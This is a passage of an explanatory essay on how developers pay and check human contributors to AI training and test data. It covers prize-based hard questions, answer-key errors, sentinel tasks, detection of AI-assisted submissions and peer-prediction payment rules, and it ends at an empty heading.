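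*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Contributors first had to test their questions on leading models. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to human reviewers. The public version has 2,500 questions. Only 550 questions could win money, about 4% of those that passed the test, so the likely reward for most contributors was co-authorship of the paper.

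The organisers awarded the prizes to the questions they judged best, but a question was eligible only if the models had failed to answer it correctly. The check on its answer was less strict, since reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits and repairs, each on a sample of 200 questions, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the estimate was about 18%.

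FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The organisers, whose own figure was 18%, replied that much of the difference comes from how many people check each question. Their figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They also argued that some answers rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which an outsider can't easily confirm. This is a reasonable defence of some questions, but readers have to take those answers on trust.

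A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It reviewed all 2,500 questions, passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation. Among faults in the answers themselves, the most common in every subject was that the answer was incorrect. The team works at Alibaba, which develops models, and used models' answers as part of its evidence. Some revised answers may therefore lean towards the answers models already give, although human experts made the final decisions.

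### A bonus for coverage

Developers can also pay contributors to spread their work over more subjects. *INCLUDE-2.0*, another test set, did this for people who collected questions from existing exams in their own languages. A contributor who chose money over co-authorship, and who delivered up to 2,000 question-and-answer pairs, earned

$$P = N(r + b)m$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $r$ the base rate per pair, $b$ a bonus of $0.05 per pair if the exam needed manual preparation, and $m$ a multiplier for variety. The multiplier is 1.05 for one or two subject areas and 1.10 for three or more. For 600 pairs at a base rate of $0.60, with the preparation bonus, the payment is $600 \times 0.65 \times 1.10 = \$429$ for three subjects and $600 \times 0.65 \times 1.05 = \$409.50$ for two.

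A third subject therefore adds $19.50 to the payment. The contributor could earn slightly more by adding 29 pairs from an exam they had already found. The payment rises much more sharply at one point, the 501st pair, when the base rate for all pairs increases from $0.50 to $0.60. With the preparation bonus and two subjects, that pair adds about $53.

A bonus this small might persuade someone who already has a third exam to submit it, but it probably wouldn't persuade anyone to spend an afternoon looking for one. It also stops growing after the third subject and is the same whichever subject the contributor adds. The finished set has 28,000 questions on language and linguistics, 133 on geography and 47 on journalism and media. That doesn't prove the bonus failed, since there may be few journalism exams to collect, and about a fifth of the questions came from data that was already public. But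 if Romanou and colleagues had wanted more journalism questions, paying a higher rate for them would have been more direct.

### Recruiting people who think differently

A developer can look for unusual people instead of paying for unusual items. Most recruiting is based on background. Outlier, for example, asks on its page for a master's degree or doctorate, and for attendance at or a degree from one of the top 200 universities. This selects for expertise, but probably also for people who learned from the same textbooks, and the model may well have trained on those textbooks too.

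Temperament may matter as well. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a very heavy user of AI coding tools might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what a model can do. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because such users see a model fail many times a day.

Some companies recruit neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or ADHD. PYMNTS's *How Neurodivergent Workers Could Provide Value in AI Training* collects claims about their value. More than half the staff of Enabled Intelligence, which labels data for US defence and intelligence agencies, identify as neurodiverse. The software company UiPath says that neurodivergent contributors from its partner AutonomyWorks were "150 percent more productive" at labelling data and training models than other people. UiPath was describing its own partnership, and the figure is hard to interpret without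 knowing who the other people were and how the company chose them.

There is little research on this. In *Understanding the experience of neurodivergent workers in image and text data annotation* (2023), Garrison, Singh and colleagues gave participants labelling tasks and interviewed them after each one. They concluded that the participants' "diverse annotations" would be valuable to employers. They also found that some participants worked at speeds that would have earned them less than the minimum wage on some tasks, which is hard to reconcile with UiPath's claim. Temple and George Mason Universities' *Virtual Job Assistants to Prep Workers with Neurodevelopmental Disabilities* (2022) describes a pilot study with eight neurodivergent people.

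Two projects on language that demeans autistic people are just as small. *AUTALIC* (2024) had nine volunteer contributors, at least three of them neurodivergent, and *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) had six, four of them neurodivergent. Such projects have good reason to ask autistic people, who are likely to notice insults that others miss, but this doesn't show that autistic people would supply what a model lacks in chemistry or law.

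The case for neurodivergent contributors also mixes two claims. The companies mostly praise steady attention to repetitive work, which would make labels more consistent, whereas a developer trying to fill a model's gaps wants answers that differ from the ones it already has. Someone could be good at both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. None of these studies shows that a model learned more from neurodivergent contributors than from others. A developer could test for different answers directly by giving applicants a few open questions and comparing their answers with the model's.

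### What else a prize for failure buys

The main objection to paying contributors for questions that a model fails is that a model can fail for reasons other than a gap in its knowledge. The question may be a trick or exploit a quirk of that one model. The contributor's answer may also be wrong, in which case a correct response from the model counts as a failure.

Wrong answers are the most serious of these problems, because a filter for difficulty concentrates them. Suppose that 4% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong answer key, and that no model happened to give the same wrong answer. All 2,800 would pass the filter and make up about 22% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

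One exam question that Zhai and colleagues reproduce is about systems that speed up a large language model by having a second model draft its text, which the large model accepts or rejects token by token. The question asked what share of tokens the large model should accept if the two models are identical. The answer key gave a share below 1, on the grounds that hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory the share is exactly 1, so a model that answered correctly lost credit. On the questions whose wording or answer the auditors changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% after the changes.

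A bonus for confident mistakes, like the one in *Beat the Machine*, could make this worse. A capable model is often confident when it is right, so if the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be scored as a confident mistake. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the key. *Beat the Machine* depended on its judges for this reason, but judging whether a page is hateful is much easier than checking a result in quantum chemistry.

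Quirks and tricks are easier to limit. *Humanity's Last Exam* tested text questions on six models, so a quirk of one model was rarely enough to get a question through. It also encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This removes lucky guesses, but it also gives contributors practice at adjusting a question until the models fail, which can make the question harder without testing more knowledge. A single failed attempt is also weak evidence of a gap, because a model that solves a problem one time in five will usually fail on a single try.

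A wrong answer key does more harm in training than in a test, because training would reward the model for repeating the error. Whether such hard examples improve models at all is a separate question. The obvious remedy for wrong keys is to pay for agreement between experts, as GPQA did, but that is expensive. If two experts had spent an hour apiece on each of the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, at $100 an hour, the checking would have cost $500,000, as much as the exam's whole prize pool.

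## How is work checked when the right answer can be known?

Having a second expert solve every item is too expensive for most work, so buyers combine cheaper checks. None of these checks measures effort directly, so buyers also need a payment rule that makes careful work worth the effort for contributors. AI assistants have made such a rule harder to design.

### The standard checks

An entry test compares an applicant's answers with known correct answers before any paid work begins. Suppose it has ten questions with two options each and a pass mark of eight. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, someone who is right on 70% of questions passes 38% of the time, and someone who is right on 90% passes 93% of the time. A longer test would separate them better, but applicants often take these tests unpaid. People may also perform differently when they are trying to get the job than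 they do after a couple of hundred items.

Gold questions are items whose right answer the buyer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Their answers must be beyond dispute, and contributors must not be able to pick them out. Preference comparisons rarely have one right answer, so Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use a reward model to find those that do. The buyer keeps the pairs for which the model's predicted probability that one response is preferred is closest to 0 or 1. When they selected the most extreme tenth of pairs this way, the model's predictions matched more than 90% of the recorded choices on most of the six data sets they tried. They suggest that experts then filter the selected pairs, and they recommend having a few tens to a hundred gold questions because contributors can exploit a small set.

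They tested the idea on Prolific with 90 people, who each saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two pairs were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the rest. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. With the disguised questions, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other pairs and people who failed on 81.1%. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions seem to separate careful people from careless ones better, but this could easily be chance, because the two gaps differ by only four percentage points and each half had just 45 people. Two questions are also too few in practice, because someone guessing would pass one time in four.

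Another drawback of choosing gold questions by a reward model's certainty is that a chatbot can probably answer them correctly too, so a contributor who pastes every item into ChatGPT would pass.

In repeated labelling, several people answer the same item independently and the buyer takes the majority answer. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%, at three or five times the cost. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had five people label each quotation from a series of community meetings and kept the labels that at least three chose. They also used agreement to choose their check questions, which for one set of meetings were quotations on which at least 13 of 15 earlier contributors had agreed.

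Work that takes hours is too expensive to repeat five times, so buyers add layers of review by more senior people. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a test of office work whose tasks take a person 2.3 hours on average, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,715 proposed tasks. Experts kept 595 that came from real office needs and had a clear description and end product. Three senior experts then independently judged the difficulty and feasibility of each task. Tasks needed approval from two of them, which left 282, and the team chose its final 100 from those.

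Reviewers who see a plausible answer are inclined to accept it. In blind re-solving, a second expert avoids this by solving the problem without seeing the first expert's answer, as GPQA's checkers did. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. They then agree on about 64% of items, and the agreed answer is right more than 99% of the time. The buyer has to send the other 36% to a third expert or throw them away, which adds to the cost.

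Automated graders cost the least per item once they are built. Zhou and colleagues removed requirements that were too subjective to check reliably and turned each task's rubric into code. They then compared the code's results with human scores and resolved the differences. Their rubrics also deduct points for unintended damage to a file, which someone would have to repair. Such a grader can check every submission, but only for the faults its builders anticipated.

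### Weighing contributors by their accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless contributor as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and each person's accuracy together, without gold questions. It starts with a guess at the answers, uses the guess to estimate each person's accuracy, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps.

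Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and Cal barely reads them. All three agree on 49. Cal alone disagrees with the other two on 33, Ben alone on 10 and Ann alone on 8. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that the correct answer is "yes" as often as "no", and that each person is as accurate when it is "yes" as when it is "no".

The method first takes the majority answer as correct. By that standard, Ann is right on 92 questions, Ben on 90 and Cal on 67. On eight questions, Ann disagrees with both Ben and Cal. The probability that she is right and they are both wrong is 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.33, or 0.030. The probability that she is wrong and they are both right is 0.08 × 0.90 × 0.67, or 0.048. The chance that Ann is right on one of these eight questions is therefore 0.030/(0.030 + 0.048), or about 39%.

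The method does the same for the other three patterns. It then recalculates everyone's accuracy, counting each of Ann's eight lone answers as 0.39 of a correct answer. The new accuracies change the probabilities, and so on until the numbers stop moving:

| | Ann's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when she disagrees with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 92% | 90% | 67% | 39% |
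| After one revision | 91% | 89% | 62% | 46% |
| Final estimate | 95% | 85% | 60% | 70% |

By the end, the method chooses Ann's answers over the majority's on those eight questions. Ann and Ben agree most of the time, and Cal agrees with Ann slightly more often than with Ben. This is enough to show that Cal's agreement with Ben is little evidence that Ben is right. The buyer can use the corrected answers and stop giving Cal work.

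The full method doesn't need the simplifying assumptions. It estimates how common each answer is and, for each true answer, how often each contributor gives each possible response. It can therefore identify a contributor who always clicks "yes", whose response gives no information about the item.

Its main weakness is that it assumes people make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cal both copy from the same chatbot, they agree even when the chatbot is wrong, and the method would rate both highly and mark Ann down. Some peer-scoring methods try to discount this kind of agreement.

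### Choosing a bonus when only a sample is checked

Suppose a contributor makes 1,000 preference comparisons a week and the buyer can afford to check only some of them. The buyer must decide in advance how the results of those checks will affect pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. It defines quality as the share of comparisons the contributor actually considers, and assumes the contributor answers the rest by coin flip.

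When two answers are nearly equally good, even a careful contributor will often disagree with an expert. On three of the four data sets examined, an expert would need to check 100 to 500 comparisons per contributor to judge the quality of their work reasonably well. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay for this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

One proposal is to show contributors some pairs of answers twice and count how often their two choices match. In the proposal's model, someone who considers every pair might match 99% of the time, and someone who considers 80% of pairs would match 89% of the time. On a set of close calls, the same two people might agree with an expert 60% and 58% of the time, which makes them very hard to tell apart. Repetition doesn't catch a contributor who always picks the longer answer without reading either, because their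 choices will match every time.

The team compares two payment rules. An all-or-nothing rule pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough checks, while a linear rule pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. The benchmark is the value a buyer would get if it could observe quality directly. Both rules fall short of it by an amount that shrinks as the buyer checks more:

$$\text{linear: order } \frac{1}{In} \qquad\qquad \text{all-or-nothing: order } \frac{1}{\sqrt{In \log n}}$$

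$n$ is the number of items the buyer checks for each contributor, and $I$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much the buyer learns about the contributor's quality from one checked item. $I$ is large when a small drop in care noticeably changes the chance of passing. In the example above, for someone who considers 90% of pairs, $I$ is about 4.3 for a repeated pair and 0.04 for an expert's check of a close call, so one repeated pair gives about as much information as 100 expert checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the linear rule, but only to about 44% under the all-or-nothing rule.

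Checking makes pay depend partly on luck. Most people dislike unpredictable pay, so a buyer has to offer more to make up for it. Under a linear rule, one unlucky check costs the contributor little, and luck averages out over many checks. Under an all-or-nothing rule, more checks make the test more precise, but contributors respond by easing off until they are only just safely above the pass mark. Their chance of losing the whole bonus through bad luck therefore shrinks only slowly as checks are added.

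The case for linear pay is weaker than the formulas suggest, because they describe how fast the shortfall shrinks but not how large it is. An all-or-nothing bonus could still be better when the buyer checks only a few items. If contributors don't mind risk, a linear rule needs only one check to reach the ideal. Earlier work found that all-or-nothing bonuses approach the ideal much faster than linear ones when contributors can choose only between a few levels of effort. The paper on gold questions notes that a pass mark gives the buyer firmer control over how much effort people choose, and its experiment used an all-or-nothing bonus. Neither team has compared the two rules on real contributors.

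### When an assistant does most of the work

Many labelling tools now suggest an answer for the contributor to correct. Schroeder and colleagues tested the effect of this on 410 contributors, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. Those people adopted the suggestions so readily that the final mix of labels changed significantly. They felt more confident but didn't work faster. When the team used these labels to test language models, the models appeared to perform better. The share of people failing the check questions hardly changed, so a buyer relying on those questions would not have noticed the shift.

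A rational contributor has a reason to accept such suggestions. Suppose the assistant is wrong with probability $p$, and the contributor chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1. Effort $e$ catches an error with probability $e$ and costs the contributor $e^2/2$. If the buyer pays $R$ for each correct item, the contributor's expected gain is

$$R(1 - p + pe) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

which is highest at $e = Rp$. To get an effort of 0.5, the buyer must pay 5 per correct item when the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 1% error rate, the buyer would be paying almost 50 an item for effort that costs the contributor 0.125, and accuracy would rise only from 99% to 99.5%. Most of the money rewards the contributor for answers that the assistant had already got right.

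Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a firm might rationally respond by dropping the human check or choosing a less reliable assistant that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon recommend assistants whose failures are predictable, so people know where to look.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the assistant's error rate, $p$, approaches zero. The result covers bonuses for gold questions, pass marks, and pay for agreeing with other contributors. For pay rules that are linear in accuracy, pay must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$. For more complicated rules and contributors who don't mind risk,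 the minimum grows like $\log(1/p)$, which only doubles when $p$ falls from 10% to 1%.

The proof requires the same payment rule to work at every error rate. A buyer who knew that the assistant was wrong 1% of the time could pay a modest fixed bonus for final accuracy above, say, 99.25%. But telling 99.5% accuracy from 99% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,000 checked items, compared with about 300 to tell 95% from 90%. A better assistant would therefore still make effort expensive to sustain, because the buyer would have to pay for more checking.

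### Sentinel tasks

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose paying contributors to catch errors the buyer has planted. On a small share $\rho$ of items, called sentinel tasks, the buyer deliberately makes the assistant's suggestion wrong and pays a bonus $b$ if the contributor corrects it. Ordinary gold questions are not a substitute, because the assistant's suggestion is usually right and a contributor who accepts every suggestion will pass.

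The contributor now expects to gain $\rho b e - e^2/2$, which is highest at $e = \rho b$. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, effort is again 0.5. The buyer pays the bonus on 2.5% of items (5% × 0.5), which averages 0.25 per item. This cost is the same whether the assistant is wrong 10% of the time or 1%, because its error rate doesn't appear in the formula. The buyer also pays to create the sentinels and to have them labeled, even though it already knows their labels.

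The scheme depends on contributors not recognising the sentinels. If they can partly tell, and put the chance that an ordinary item is a sentinel at 4% instead of 5%, their effort on ordinary items falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can always tell, they collect every bonus and make no effort on ordinary items. Hundreds of people discussing the same project on Slack could probably learn to spot poorly disguised sentinels quite quickly.

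Buyers can make sentinels by altering correct suggestions or by reusing real mistakes that people have corrected. Altered suggestions are easy to produce in bulk, but may not resemble the assistant's own errors. If the buyer shifts a numerical label too little, a careful contributor may reasonably accept it, and if the shift is too large, anyone will see it. Past mistakes look natural, but there are fewer of them as the assistant improves. They also include only mistakes that someone caught, so the subtlest errors are missing.

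Yin and colleagues argue that when most of the effort goes into checking, it matters less if planted errors don't closely resemble real ones. A proofreader has to read the whole page to find a planted error and will come across the real ones too. The argument is persuasive for proofreading but less so for a legal rubric, where someone might catch a wrong date by skimming and still miss a misread precedent.

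The evidence so far comes from simulations. On data from a Pew Research Center survey, sentinel payments combined with better selection of items to label matched the alternatives' statistical precision for about 80% less money. The method still did better when the simulated contributors made only 25–75% of the expected effort. But these contributors were modeled to respond to bonuses as the theory assumes, so a trial with paid people who can talk to each other would be a much harder test.

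Sentinels of this kind also require the buyer to control the assistant. If contributors secretly use their own chatbot, the buyer needs items that the chatbot gets wrong on its own, and filling a data set with such items makes it less representative of ordinary work.

### How often contributors use AI

The best measurements of how often workers use AI to answer come from online research studies, which share some workers and platforms with AI training but usually involve shorter tasks. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared people's donated ChatGPT histories with their work records on Prolific. The 408 participants all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had made 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They had used ChatGPT to help with an answer in 1% of those submissions, with no detectable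 rise over time.

More than two-thirds of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% said they had ever used AI on a study, and an anonymous counting method gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the people who donated their histories, at least 43% of the sample had used it on a study, so many people probably don't admit it or don't remember.

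Other estimates of AI use vary widely with the platform and the task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short privacy survey in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of written responses on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. Stanford GSB reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted using AI for some of their survey work.

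In the best-known early estimate, Veselovsky and colleagues concluded in 2023 that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a text. According to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), later work by the same group found that up to 24% of people did so even after being asked not to. Chatbots are particularly good at summarising, so these figures are not a good guide to crowd work in general.

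The 1% figure probably understates how often people use AI when they do AI training work. Sehgal and colleagues measured only ChatGPT use, but three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services more than once a month. They found that AI use was more likely on submissions that paid more and took longer, and AI training tasks such as writing a rubric can take hours. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for contractors at firms such as Mercor or Surge AI.

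AI-written answers are detected mainly from how contributors behave while answering. Software for recognising AI-written text is unreliable, especially on short answers, and people do only slightly better than chance. Xu and Malkin instead recorded keystrokes and pasting, since a long answer entered with few keystrokes probably came from somewhere else. This method can't distinguish someone who had a chatbot write the answer from someone who had it correct their grammar. Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. On Prolific, no AI use was detected among 50 people who were asked not to use it, but disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

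Prolific's own detector tracks more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching tabs. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that 98.7% of the answers the detector flagged in testing were AI-assisted, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. These figures imply that nearly a third or more of the test answers involved AI. If only 1% of real submissions involve AI, then even if the detector caught them all, it would wrongly flag about six honest submissions for every ten it rightly flagged. A buyer who refused to pay for flagged submissions would then leave many honest people unpaid.

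In practice, researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats, which Prolific's detector doesn't examine. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song have registered a trial of whether higher pay, bonuses and penalties change how much people use AI (*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, 2026), but have not yet reported results.

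A few people make most of the assisted submissions, so checking each contributor's record across many jobs may work better than judging one answer at a time. In the Prolific data, removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the share of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. The intermediaries in AI training already hold such records, along with logs from their monitoring software, but they would have to identify the heavy users before paying them.

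## How can honest answers be rewarded when nobody knows the right one?

Gold questions and sentinel tasks require the buyer to know some of the answers. Developers also pay for many judgments where nobody knows the right answer, such as which of two sound explanations is clearer. The buyer can still compare contributors' answers with one another. Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to do this that are incentive-compatible, meaning that contributors earn the most by working honestly and carefully.

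### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two contributors whenever they give the same answer to the same item. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows what is wrong with this rule, using an example about product ratings that also fits chatbot answers. Suppose contributors mark each chatbot answer as sound or flawed, and half of the answers are sound. A careful reader marks 85% of the sound answers as sound, but also 45% of the flawed ones, because some flaws are easy to miss. Careful readers therefore mark 65% of all the answers as sound.

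Suppose Dana is paid when her rating matches the next reader's, and she finds what looks like a flaw in an answer. There is a 79% chance that the answer is flawed, but she expects the next reader to mark it "sound" 54% of the time, so she earns more by marking it "sound" too. The incentive to hide a flaw is stronger when fewer readers would notice it. If only one reader in ten would notice a misquoted precedent, a lawyer who notices it will match a colleague 10% of the time by reporting it and 90% of the time by marking the answer "sound".

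People can also earn more under this rule by not reading the items. In this example, two careful readers agree on 62.5% of the items. Someone who marks everything "sound" agrees with a careful reader on 65%, and if everyone does this, they agree on 100%.

Output agreement works only if each contributor thinks their own answer is the one others are most likely to give. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this the self-dominating assumption and mentions a variant, the peer truth serum, that relies on a weaker one. The variant divides the payment for agreement by the answer's frequency. Dana would then expect about 0.46/0.35 ≈ 1.3 for "flawed" and 0.54/0.65 ≈ 0.8 for "sound", so she reports the flaw. But if the buyer fixes those frequencies in advance, contributors can all mark everything "flawed" and collect 1/0.35 = 2.86 per item, compared with an average of 1.18 for honest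 work.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues proposed a remedy that they named peer prediction. The buyer uses each contributor's report to forecast what another contributor will report on the same item, and pays according to how good the forecast turns out to be:

$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{the other person's report} \mid \text{your report})$$

If Dana reports "flawed", the buyer forecasts a 54% chance that the other reader will mark the answer "sound" and a 46% chance of "flawed". This matches her own belief, so her expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. If she reports "sound", the forecast becomes 71% and 29%, and her expected score falls to −0.75. The buyer can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply them until careful reading is worth the trouble, without changing which report is best.

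A logarithmic score is highest, on average, when the forecast matches what the contributor really believes, and an honest report produces that forecast. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no contributor gains by reporting dishonestly if everyone else is honest.

To make the forecasts, the buyer has to know how common sound answers are and how often readers make each kind of mistake. Contributors have to share those beliefs and trust the buyer to do the calculation. A buyer with years of data on one kind of task might meet these conditions for that task, but probably not for a new one.

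Peer prediction also has dishonest equilibria. If everyone marks everything "sound", everyone scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 on every item, while honest work averages −0.63. A lone contributor who reported flaws would lose money. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof for the case where two people judge one item with two possible answers and report only their answers. In that case, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has another equilibrium that pays more and gives the buyer no information.

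### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

With several items, the buyer can estimate how often two people would agree without reading the items. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this idea in a rule for yes-or-no judgments. In the rule's simplest form, a contributor earns 1 point for matching a peer on an item they both judged. The buyer then subtracts 1 point if the contributor's answer on a second item matches the peer's answer on a third.

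Careful readers in Dana's example agree on 62.5% of shared items, and their answers to different items match 54.5% of the time, so each earns 0.08 per item on average. If everyone marks everything "sound", their answers always match, on both shared and different items, so they earn nothing. A single contributor who answers without reading also earns nothing when the others are careful, because that contributor's answers match a peer's equally often on shared and different items.

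The buyer no longer needs to know the error rates, but the rule assumes that the items are alike in advance, that contributors can't tell which items will count as shared, that those who try are right more often than not, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Under these conditions, full effort and honest reporting form the best-paid equilibrium. Marking everything "sound" is still an equilibrium, but it pays zero. If everyone swaps the two labels, they earn as much as honest people do, but they would have to coordinate for no gain. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each item has some chance, however small, of going to someone who reports truthfully, even if the system doesn't know who that is.

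The drawback is that the scores are noisy. A careful contributor averages only 0.08 per item, while individual scores range from −1 to 1, so they would need about 300 scored items for their average to be two standard errors above zero. They would need far fewer on a clearer task.

The rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two people grade essays from 1 to 5. When one gives a 1, the other is more likely than usual to give a 1 or a 2. If both report 1 whenever they think an essay deserves a 1 or a 2, they agree more often and earn more, but the buyer can't tell the two grades apart. Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given each other's work. The condition that rules it out held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

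Their solution, correlated agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers $i$ and $j$, the buyer computes

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i \text{ and } j \text{ on the same item}) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

and treats the pair as agreeing if the result is positive. A 1 and a 2 then count as a match, so the graders gain nothing by merging them. The rest of the rule is the same, including the penalty for matches on different items. The buyer needs to know only which pairs go together, not how strongly, and can estimate this from a large set of reports.

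Under correlated agreement, no combination of strategies pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the task always pays less. Some dishonest strategies can still tie with honesty. If two grades count as matching the same set of grades, a contributor can report either one for the same pay. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for ruling out such ties, which is that no two answers match the same set of answers.

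Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people find the dishonest equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite one in which these equilibria caused no apparent trouble, but it offered many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one without talking. They find the evidence that the problem matters compelling. Contributors who share a Slack channel would find it easier to coordinate.

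In *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen avoid most of the duplicated work by scoring each label against the prediction of a classifier trained on other contributors' labels. Giving every item the same label is then no longer an equilibrium, and neither is swapping the labels. The classifier has to predict the true labels better than chance, so the method suits large sets of fairly regular items.

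### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, took a different approach, which is to ask each person two things: their own answer, and what share of the others will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

$\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction for answer $j$. The first term, the information score, is positive for answers that are more common than people predicted. The sum is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

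Suppose 30% of contributors give an unusual answer, when on average people expected 15% to give it. Its information score is ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. The other 70% give the common answer, which people expected from 85%, so it scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. Anyone who predicted the 15–85 split also loses 0.07 on the prediction score, which brings their total to 0.62 if they gave the unusual answer and −0.27 if they gave the common one.

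The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think. Someone who dislikes a story expects a larger share of people to dislike it than someone who loves it does. Each of them therefore expects the average prediction to underestimate how common their own view is, even if they think they are in the minority. Dana expects only 46% of readers to find the flaw she found. With many readers, her expected information score is still 0.15 for reporting it and −0.19 for marking the answer "sound".

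Rewarding answers that are more common than predicted can bring out knowledge that a majority vote would miss. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues mention a well-known question, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes. People who know better expect many others to get it wrong, whereas those who say yes have little reason to expect disagreement. As a result, "no" is more common than predicted.

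But a mistake can also earn a high information score if it is more common than contributors predicted. If 30% of contributors misread an ambiguous instruction and the others didn't expect anyone to, the average prediction for the wrong answer might also be 15%. That answer would then score the same 0.69 as a neglected insight. The contributors who gave it would still have answered honestly, which is all the method is designed to encourage.

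Chance and collusion can also produce high scores. In a group of 20, an answer that people expected from 2% scores ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92 if only one person clicks it, by accident. If a tenth of a large group secretly agree on an answer that others expect from 1%, they score 2.3 each. But an insight that one contributor in a thousand has scores zero if people expect it to be that rare, so a developer looking for unusual thinkers could easily miss that contributor.

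The truth serum doesn't require the buyer to know any probabilities in advance, but it assumes that there are a great many contributors and that they start from the same beliefs. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this impractical for labelling, where each item usually gets only a few reports. They point out that a later version for small groups gives its highest possible reward to blind agreement. Prelec's original also has equilibria in which answers carry no information, although the honest equilibrium has the highest reward. The method has had some success in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from lists where a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented ones.

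### Labels copied from a chatbot

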